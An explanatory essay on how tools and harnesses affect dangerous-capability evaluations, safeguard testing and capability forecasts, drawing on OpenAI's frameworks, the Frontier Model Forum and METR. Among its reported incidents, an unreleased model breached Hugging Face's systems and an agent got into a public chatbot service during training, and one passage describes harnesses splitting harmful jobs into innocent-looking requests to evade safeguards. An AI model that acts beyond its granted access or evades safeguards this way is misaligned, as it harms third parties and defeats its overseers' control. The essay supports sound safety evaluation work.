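OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers three areas in which the company thinks AI could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that could create a new kind of danger. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

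Evaluators start with the model's capability. They try to approximate everything that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model (its account of who might cause the harm, and how) could get out of the model. OpenAI sets four conditions for these tests:

1. The model runs at its highest-capability settings.
2. The evaluators use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which OpenAI may have to train specially.
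3. They use the best scaffolds (harnesses) available at the time.
4. They match their methods to the access outsiders will have. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, for example, they fine-tune the model.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. It can then check the results with slower methods, such as laboratory studies or simulated attacks by experts. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and decides whether to treat the threshold as crossed or not crossed, or to ask for more research.

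If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards against each, measures how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. The safeguards may include refusals, monitoring, limits on who gets access and withholding tools from the model. One argument OpenAI accepts for the safety of a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) is that the system's design and permissions deny it the channels it would need to cause harm.

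Under this framework, a missing browser can count in a product's favour only as a safeguard, and OpenAI has to show that the safeguard works. The order of the two assessments matters because if OpenAI mistook refusals for a lack of capability, it would have no reason to check how easily an attacker could get past them. Testing without a tool that an attacker could add would cause the same mistake.

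AI Lab Watch's critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the second version with clearer thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but calls the framework underspecified, partly because the sections on safeguards generally don't say how much assurance is enough.

The condition about scaffolds is underspecified too. OpenAI doesn't list any tools in it, and "best available" is hard to apply to attackers of limited means. The High threshold for biology is about novices, who could not build the best harness but might be able to download it. OpenAI says the conditions are meant to approximate the high end of what attackers would achieve, so "best available" most sensibly means the strongest configuration the attacker in question could credibly use. Evaluators still have to decide what a novice could obtain.

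### Thresholds with tools in their definition

Several of OpenAI's thresholds refer to tools directly, though not always to the model's tools.

| Threshold | What a model would have to do | Where tools come in |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The comparison is with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention | For the second route, the model can have tools and equipment |
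| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | No mention |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | The first route describes a "tool-augmented model" |

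If a threshold is defined for a "tool-augmented model", a test without tools cannot show that a model is below it, because the test measures a different system. A failure is relevant only if the evaluator supplied reasonably good tools. For cybersecurity, these would presumably include a terminal and the programs that security researchers use to reverse-engineer software.

OpenAI's summaries of this threshold have varied. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical. Its restatement of the threshold left out "tool-augmented". On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said this meant the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". The September wording is better. Someone who read only the August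 version might think the threshold was about what Astra could do by itself and dismiss a successful test because the evaluators had supplied the software.

The designation applies to the model, even in products that lack those tools. A chat application built on Astra might have no way to scan a network. That would be relevant to the application's safeguards, but Astra would still be designated Critical.

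The 2021 baseline raises a separate problem because it fixes the comparison group's tools. Suppose a trial gives one group of novices an AI model and today's software, and gives the other only what existed in 2021. If a good laboratory-planning program that doesn't use AI came out in 2024, only the first group would have it, and the difference between the groups would include the program's contribution as well as the model's. An evaluator could separate the two by adding a third group with today's software and no AI model. However, the 2021 baseline helps evaluators notice gradual increases in danger. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the latest tools, including earlier AI models, each increase might look small even if the total since 2021 was large.

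### Why OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound

Even when evaluators meet all four conditions, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this position and keeps the "tool-augmented model" and the 2021 baseline. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act.

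A lower bound is not enough to show that a model is below a threshold. The evaluator also needs an estimate of how much better tools could add. In symbols, if s is the measured score, g is the largest gain an attacker could plausibly achieve and T is the threshold, the model is below the threshold only if

s + g < T

If the threshold T is 70% and stronger tools can add up to g = 20 points, a model that scores 40% on a hacking test stays below the threshold, but one that scores 60% might not. Nobody knows g in advance, however. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when evaluators replaced one harness with another, so even a 30-point margin would have been too small there.

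OpenAI handles this uncertainty with safety margins. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It did this with Astra in August, when it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It gathered more evidence and ran more tests before the formal designation in September.

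OpenAI also notes in the newer framework that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish one. A model that fails an easier version of a dangerous task probably cannot do the task itself, but passing the easier version is weak evidence that it can. This reasoning is sound if the model had adequate tools.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to "state-of-the-art evaluations", but its account of risk assessment doesn't repeat the conditions about refusals and the best available scaffolds. Those conditions matter most for tools, and they appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy OpenAI wrote for itself. The newer document is a public summary for the purposes of the EU Code, so OpenAI may have fuller rules internally. OpenAI (2026) also said, when it published the summary, that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation"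 of its approach.

OpenAI is revising that foundation. In August 2026, it said that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on another framework, for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for either existing framework by the beginning of December. In 2025, it had expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models became Critical, but Astra appears to have reached that level before the update.

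The rewrite will probably keep capability and safeguards separate. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage, and asking whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access".

### An industry view of whose tools count

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a somewhat different approach to attackers' tools. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging practice, mainly among its member companies, and sets no binding rules. It says capability assessments play a similar role in the safety frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests for them and uses the results to decide what to do next.

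The Forum describes three kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. A threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack, for instance by giving novices a harmless version of the task and measuring how much a model helps them.

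| Assessment | Whose tools count | How strong they should be | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, capability | The attacker in the threat model | The best scaffolds available at the time | Refusals removed as far as possible |
| OpenAI, deployment | The users, and the model itself, in the planned deployment | Whatever the deployment makes possible | On |
| Frontier Model Forum, relative | No particular attacker's | The same techniques for both models | Evaluators check whether refusals caused low scores |
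| Frontier Model Forum, bottleneck | The relevant attacker's | What that attacker could realistically obtain, perhaps with a margin for better techniques | Reduced, often with a specially trained model |
| Frontier Model Forum, threat simulation | Those of the people or AI system in the scenario | Close to those in a real attack | Off to measure the underlying risk; a simulation can also test proposed safeguards |

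The Forum calls the bottleneck approach "maximal capability evaluations", but sets the maximum according to who the attacker is. Sophisticated attackers might remove a model's safety restrictions, while less sophisticated ones rely on easily available tools and common jailbreaks. OpenAI's "best available" scaffolds could therefore exceed what the Forum would grant in an evaluation that assumes a novice attacker. For a well-funded group of experts, the two standards should lead to much the same tools.

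Evaluators can match the tools to the attacker only if the developer's policy describes one, and Zhang found that some policies don't. Under those policies, evaluators would have to invent an attacker before they could choose the tools.

The Forum also points out that attackers could combine a model that is good at generating ideas but bad at carrying them out with one that has the opposite strengths. Each could fail a bottleneck assessment that the pair would pass. Another company's model therefore belongs on the evaluator's list of tools, along with the terminal and the scanner, because few attackers would have difficulty getting access to one.

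### Do companies test the most capable version?

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies generally don't do this testing. The post mainly concerns versions trained for one dangerous task, such as designing new biological weapons. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so.

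In the discussion below the post, one commenter objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist when the developer releases it, because other people later build better scaffolds and fine-tuned versions. Someone replies that this is true, but that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and don't seem to test those either. This is a good reply, because a developer can test the coding agent its own engineers already use, even if it can't test a harness that somebody will write next year.

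OpenAI tested task-specific versions in at least one case, when Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for misuse before its release. OpenAI was about to publish the weights, so this training fits the *Preparedness Framework*'s condition that tests match the access outsiders will have. The framework doesn't clearly require such training for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers.

The best argument for weaker testing is that a model far from a threshold doesn't need the strongest test. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument about relative assessments. If a new model is only slightly better than one that was far from dangerous, it would still be far from the threshold even if the measurement error were large. A company that releases a small, cheap model every few weeks could hardly build an attacker's harness for each one, and the effort would be better spent on its strongest model.

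This argument is persuasive for models that are clearly behind the frontier, but it has two weaknesses where tools are concerned. If the developer judged the older model safe after testing it with poor tools, relying on that judgment repeats the mistake for the new model. The new model may also use tools better than the old one, even if the two score similarly on biology questions. The evaluator would have to give both models the same tools to find out.

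The Forum accepts that the defence also becomes weaker as models improve. Close to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark may represent real progress towards a dangerous ability, and the Forum says developers may prefer to test too many models in depth rather than miss a dangerous one.

A developer can avoid some expensive testing by treating a model as High and applying the corresponding safeguards, since it then no longer needs to prove that the model is below High. It still needs to know whether the model is Critical. Critical is the highest threshold, so once a model reaches it, the safety of the product depends on the safeguards.

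### When the tools are too dangerous to grant

In 2026, OpenAI ran into a practical limit on how far it could follow its own standard. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company immediately paused work in its research clusters where frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. By 18 August, some Astra evaluations had met the new security requirements, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

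By November, OpenAI had concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI now trains and tests models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during the research stage.

These precautions seem justified, but they make it harder to reproduce an attacker's tools. An evaluator can copy a scanner into a sandbox and build a simulated network for the model to attack. But an attacker's agent with internet access can also look up a flaw reported that morning, download a program the evaluator never thought of, or ask another company's model for help. A model's failure in the sandbox is therefore weaker evidence that such an attacker would fail than the quality of the installed tools suggests.

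A simulation can also make a task too easy. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says its biology evaluations cover information about five stages of creating a biological threat, as well as the model's ability to work directly with relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. In a sealed environment, the evaluator would have to simulate the supplier. If the simulated supplier accepts every order, the test leaves out checks that a real supplier might make. The Frontier Model Forum notes a similar problem in trials with novices, where the organisers provide a laboratory and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find without help.

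Evaluators therefore need to report which tools were real, which were simulated and which they left out for safety. Otherwise, a reader might take "the best available scaffolds" to include a live internet connection that the model never had. Evaluators also need the logs, because isolation can fail. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got into a public chatbot service during a training task. If that had happened in an evaluation, the agent would have had a tool nobody had granted.

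### Results before and after safeguards

OpenAI's two assessments produce different results, and a developer could publish only the more flattering one. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report both. Results without safeguards show what could happen if an attacker got past the protections or stole the model, while results with safeguards show whether the protections work. The article's review of reporting on models such as Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 found that most companies published only one of the two.

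They illustrate the point with four models, all now old. First they measured the models' knowledge by asking about potentially dangerous chemistry in wording harmless enough to avoid refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to harmless versions | Compliance with dangerous versions |
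|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied much more often. An evaluator with only the knowledge scores would have thought them equally risky, while one with only the compliance figures would have missed that o1 scored higher on knowledge than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would be more dangerous if its refusals failed. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a substitute. They present the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

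Their argument needs an addition when tools are involved, because the results before and after safeguards are comparable only if the model had the same tools both times. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks in each of four setups, with these invented results:

| Tools | Tasks completed with safeguards off | Tasks completed with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| The chat product's tools | 20 | 2 |
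| An attacker's tools, through the API | 60 | 25 |

A developer that reported 60 successes before safeguards and 2 after would seem to have prevented 58. But much of that drop would come from taking away the attacker's tools. Against an attacker who kept them, the safeguards would prevent 35 successes and leave 25. Safeguards could easily be less effective against an attacker with tools, since a harness can do things that a person typing into a chat window would find tedious, such as splitting a harmful job into many innocent-looking requests.

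Each figure is relevant to a different decision. The 60 belongs in the capability assessment. The developer should consider the 25 before opening the API to the public. The 2 describes the chat product, if its users cannot attach anything to it.

### A threshold that leaves tools out

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, recently proposed that AI developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest setting these thresholds using perplexity as a shared measure for the whole industry, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and measuring it involves no tools.

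Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. If it gave every one a probability of one in two, its perplexity would be 2. Lower is better.

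An evaluator who measures perplexity doesn't have to choose a browser or a harness, and the release of a better scanner doesn't make the figure out of date. But the figure doesn't reflect what a scanner adds, so the same model would have the same perplexity in a chat window and at the centre of an attacker's network of programs. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

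Perplexity might still be useful as an early signal that a model needs closer testing. But it could not show whether a model with tools can break into a well-defended system. The other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to test that, and someone would have to choose which tools the model gets.

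## Which configuration makes a forecast reliable

Developers and governments want to know in advance when models will reach a capability threshold. The usual method is to plot test scores against release dates and extend the line. Every score comes from a model with a particular set of tools, so a forecaster needs a rule for which tools each model gets.

### Three rules for a trend line

If a forecaster gives every model the same configuration, the trend line tracks improvement in the models. Using the best configuration available at each date tracks what people could achieve, and using the product on sale at each date tracks what most people use.

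Suppose better models add 10 points a year to a test score and better tools add 5. Suppose also that products get new tools a year late and all three lines start at 40%.

| Rule | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Product of each date | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Best configuration of each date | 40% | 55% | 70% |

After two years, the fixed-configuration trend is still right about the models, but it underpredicts achievable performance by 10 points.

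Mixing the rules causes a different error. If the first point on the line is the 40% from the fixed configuration and the last is the 70% from the best one, the line rises by 15 points a year. Treating that rise as progress in models overstates their progress by half. Comparing two models' ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses would be the same kind of mistake. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, warns that forecasts built on published scores often contain this error unnoticed.

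Real trends are less regular than the example. Gains shrink near the top of a test because scores cannot pass 100%, and the contribution from tools may change from year to year. Forecasters can avoid the first problem by using a measure with no maximum score, such as Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain or the length of task a model can complete.

### How METR keeps its results comparable

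METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. To find it, METR estimates how long each task takes a person, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR uses practice tasks to choose a harness for each new model, as in its elicitation guidelines, and then runs the model six times on each test task. Most measurements use one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals before the harness carries out the best one.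 In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which AISI developed. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new setup so that a change in the test would not be mistaken for a change in the models. OpenAI cites this as an example of what a standardised setup is for.

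METR also ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 minutes under Inspect. Both models had significantly higher task scores under Vivaria, probably because its harness and prompts suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same under both systems. METR attributes most of the changes in Time Horizon 1.1 to the new tasks and to chance.

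Those changes were large enough to alter a forecast. The time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on the old setup and every 89 days on the new one. If each trend continued for two years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold on the old setup and about 300-fold on the new one.

A better harness might have a smaller effect. If it doubled every model's horizon, it would raise the whole line without changing its slope, so models would reach any given horizon about 89 days earlier. Tools change the slope only if their benefit grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

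Retesting old models is not always practical. Developers had withdrawn some of them, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness before they could call tools. METR kept its old estimates for those three, so its trend since 2019 still combines results from two setups.

The tasks can also become too easy. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models neared the upper limit of what the test could measure. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

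METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trend based on programming tasks may poorly predict performance on work like this, whichever tools the models have.

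### Whether an old harness holds back new models

A fixed configuration can go out of date. If new models increasingly need features that an old harness lacks, the trend line will rise too slowly.

METR (2026) reports null results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and says earlier trials of Claude Code and Codex with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also showed no major improvements. These results are fairly reassuring about METR's own tasks up to early 2026.

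Other evaluators have found larger effects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organisation made a major upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and that the models it retested did significantly better. The harness may explain only part of the improvement, since the environments and token limits changed too. Epoch AI now leaves the older results off its default chart, which seems right, because a line through both sets would show a jump that new models didn't cause.

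The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI models in Codex and in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex, so a forecast of what small models will be able to do would depend heavily on the harness. The older GPT-5 gained much more from Codex than GPT-5.4 did, but we would expect the reverse if the simple harness were holding newer models back.

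Starace's results suggest this pattern doesn't hold everywhere. He tested five models in three harnesses on the GAIA benchmark, after predicting that the more capable models would depend less on the harness. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the biggest gap between its best and worst harness, at 28 points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. The gap for Opus falls to 14 points if runs that hit a software fault count as failures. ReAct was the worst harness for Opus, so an evaluator who used only ReAct would have underestimated Opus much more than GPT-5.5.

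The ReAct harness in this experiment had a different browsing tool from the other two, so the tool may explain part of the gap. Starace also ran every model with reasoning off. Still, the results count against assuming the problem will disappear as models improve.

A forecaster can check whether an old harness is distorting the trend by occasionally running a few old and new models in a current one. If they all gain about the same amount, the old trend line is too low but has the right slope. If the newer models gain more, the old harness has failed to measure some of their progress. Token limits need the same check, since AISI found that newer models make better use of large token budgets.

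### A forecast with low and high elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., February 2025) gives separate forecasts for a fixed configuration and for the best one available. The researchers, from Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme, forecast scores on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (professional hacking-competition tasks) and RE-Bench (seven machine-learning research problems).

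Their method has two steps. First, they fit a straight line between a model's release date and its Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. Then they use an S-shaped curve to turn the rating into a benchmark score:

- Elo = c × date + d
- score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × Elo + b)))

The constants a, b, c and d are chosen to fit past results. The second formula keeps the score between 0 and 100%. For RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, they set the maximum at 1.67. They tried six methods on past data for 38 models, and this one had the second-smallest error. They chose it because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models.

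The low-elicitation forecast used scores from 17 models run on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in one simple harness with a terminal, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each attempt was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast also included scores from public leaderboards, where teams had used their own tools and harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

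Most of the outcomes come from Epoch AI, which checked a separate set of forecasts against results at the end of 2025. The minimal-harness score comes from a SWE-bench leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model a terminal. Willison, a programmer and blogger, reproduced the leaderboard's February 2026 results.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | What happened |
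|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 76.8% in a minimal harness, 80.9% at best |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% at best |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

Pimpale and colleagues forecast a 33-point gap between high-elicitation and low-elicitation scores on SWE-bench Verified. The actual gap was 4 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved both scores. The high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high, and the low-elicitation forecast was about 23 points too low.

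The forecast dates show the same pattern. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% in January 2028 with low elicitation and around March 2026 with high elicitation. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026, 16 months before the low-elicitation date. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an anonymous leaderboard page, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. If that figure is right, the high-elicitation date was very close.

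Using the same tools throughout didn't make the low-elicitation forecast accurate. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it was conservative and that models trained to reason at length might improve faster than the older models behind their trend. Such models then became standard. Developers also trained their models to work with terminals, which probably reduced the need for an elaborate harness. The harnesses also differed. The one Pimpale and colleagues used had more tools than mini-SWE-agent, but their limit of 50 messages may have held models back more than a lack of tools would.

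Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of its problems contain errors, so a score of 97% warrants some caution. A model with a terminal could also look up the human solution, so Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each project.

Forecasts of the best score erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project reports that it had expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. On Cybench, even Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. They had noted that few people had tried hard to draw out models' abilities on that benchmark, so "the best so far" was probably not very good.

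### Today's best setup as a preview of a later model

AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could be a way to forecast capabilities with few resources. If strong tools and a good harness improve today's model as much as a large increase in training compute would, the result may show roughly what a later model will do with an ordinary setup. AISI calls the idea promising but includes no test of it in its elicitation protocol.

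AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closest to testing this. It compares the SWE-bench scores of the strongest model in a simple ReAct harness and the strongest agent anyone had built at the time. Historically, each new model in the simple harness failed to match the previous generation's best agent. The best agent's score would therefore have overestimated the next model's score in that harness, though it might have been about right for a later model. The gap between the two configurations was widest in late 2024, at almost 40%, and has since shown signs of closing. AISI cannot tell whether this is because harnesses now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or harness builders haven't caught up with the newest models.

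Pimpale and colleagues' figures provide one example of a score with a strong harness anticipating what a later model would reach with a minimal one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% in 2024 with the best public harness, and by February 2026 Opus 4.5 had passed that level with a minimal harness. But this is a single case picked with hindsight, and a forecaster in 2024 would not have known how long it would take.

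A proper test would compare results task by task. Before a new model comes out, an evaluator could record which tasks the current model solves only with extra tools, then check whether the new model solves those tasks without them. If it solves a different set, the extra tools gave a wrong preview of what models would learn to do, even if the total scores match.

The idea seems most likely to work when a tool makes up for a weakness that training can fix, such as o3's trouble clicking in the right place. It is unlikely to work for a private database, because a later model without access still won't know what is in it. A preview can also be too low if the later model can use tools that today's model cannot.

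### Matching the rule to the forecast

Forecasts of adoption are best based on the product as deployed at each date, together with data on how people use it. Even a good forecast of test scores can be a poor guide to demand. In the survey that Epoch AI checked, 421 forecasters were fairly close on most benchmarks for 2025, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

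Test scores can also make products look more useful than they are. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A company planning for next year should therefore give more weight to trials of successive products on its own work than to either kind of benchmark trend.

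A fixed configuration is best for forecasting progress in models, provided the evaluator updates it from time to time and retests some older models. To forecast how much AI will speed up research inside a laboratory, the forecaster should instead use the best configuration available to the laboratory's staff, because they can use its best internal tools long before customers get them.

For misuse, forecasters should use the strongest configuration the specified attacker could credibly assemble at each date. They should also prepare for the early end of the forecast range, because predicting a capability too late is usually more dangerous than predicting it too early. Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast dated a 90% score on Cybench to December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April. A defender who planned only for December would have risked being eight months late. Even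 the high-elicitation forecast for January proved too low on this benchmark.

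## How tools released after testing weaken earlier claims

A claim that a model cannot do something can become false, even if the model never changes, if someone builds a better tool for it. For example, an evaluator who reports in March that a model cannot break into a well-defended network has tested it only with the tools available then. People may still be using the model in December, when better tools could be available.

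### Why "cannot" expires sooner than "can"

Releasing a new tool weakens an earlier claim that a model cannot do a task, because that claim has to hold in every configuration it covers and the tool adds configurations that nobody has tested. An earlier claim that the model can do the task remains true, because it needs only one configuration in which the model reliably succeeds, and that configuration still works.

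A claim that a model can do something sometimes stops being true. A model that answers questions from a private database can no longer do so if the owner closes the database, and a claim about a product may become false if the developer removes its browser. Some claims also depend on a comparison. If a trial finds that a model helps novices more than existing software does, better software could shrink that advantage, unless the evaluator keeps the comparison group's tools fixed, as OpenAI does.

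A narrow inability claim, such as "Chat application C, with the tools it had on 3 March, did not find this flaw," stays true but becomes less useful as people move to later versions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes earlier findings as incomplete when a deployment acquires new tools or responsibilities, and that description seems to fit here.

Most new tools, probably including a slightly better browser, are no reason to repeat a test. New kinds of tool do matter, and evaluators can prepare for them by recording why a model failed. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks and fails 25 of the others because it can't make sense of compiled programs. A good tool for analysing compiled programs could raise its score to as much as 55, so the release of one should prompt a new test.

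### Who adds the tool, and who notices

A developer knows about a new feature in its own product months in advance and can test the model with it before launch. Outsiders usually find out on launch day, and may never find out if the developer doesn't announce the change.

A third-party connector or harness is public, but no one may be responsible for testing models with it. Its maker may never have read a safety framework, the model's developer cannot follow every software project, and independent evaluators may have no budget to repeat an old test. A connector built to an open standard can also work with many companies' models, so one release can cast doubt on earlier claims about all of them at once.

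If a user builds a tool privately, only the user knows about it at first. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to infer what the user has built from the requests it receives. Anthropic disrupted the espionage campaign run through Claude Code even though the attackers had built the framework themselves. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have seen the requests.

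Davidson and colleagues point out that this also makes regulation harder. A government could find companies that train frontier models by monitoring who has large quantities of AI chips, but that would not reveal who is improving a finished model, because the improvements need so little computing power. They conclude that regulation needs to cover later enhancements and deployment as well as training.

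### How long a margin lasts

The tools in the original test affect how much time a developer thinks it has. Suppose a developer will treat a model as dangerous once it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 18% with the product's own tools and 30% with the strongest tools an attacker could credibly add. The model itself stays the same, but new tools raise the best score by 3 percentage points a month. (All these figures are invented.)

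- Starting from the as-deployed score: (50 − 18) ÷ 3 = 10.7 months.
- Starting from the strongest credible score: (50 − 30) ÷ 3 = 6.7 months.

The correct estimate is 6.7 months, because it is the best score that rises 3 points a month, and that score starts at 30%. A developer that knew only the 18% score would expect nearly 11 months and would be four months late.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed rate:

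| Rise in the best score per month | Months left, starting from 18% | Months left, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 points | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 points | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 points | 5.3 | 3.3 |

In practice the rate is hard to know. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed the pace at which enhancements improve as a question for future research, and also asked whether there is a ceiling on what all possible enhancements together could add to a model. They suspected that several enhancements aimed at the same task would bring diminishing returns, but didn't have enough data to check. A reliable ceiling would be useful because it could keep an inability claim from expiring. If tools could never add more than 15 points to the model's 30%, for example, the model would always stay below the threshold.

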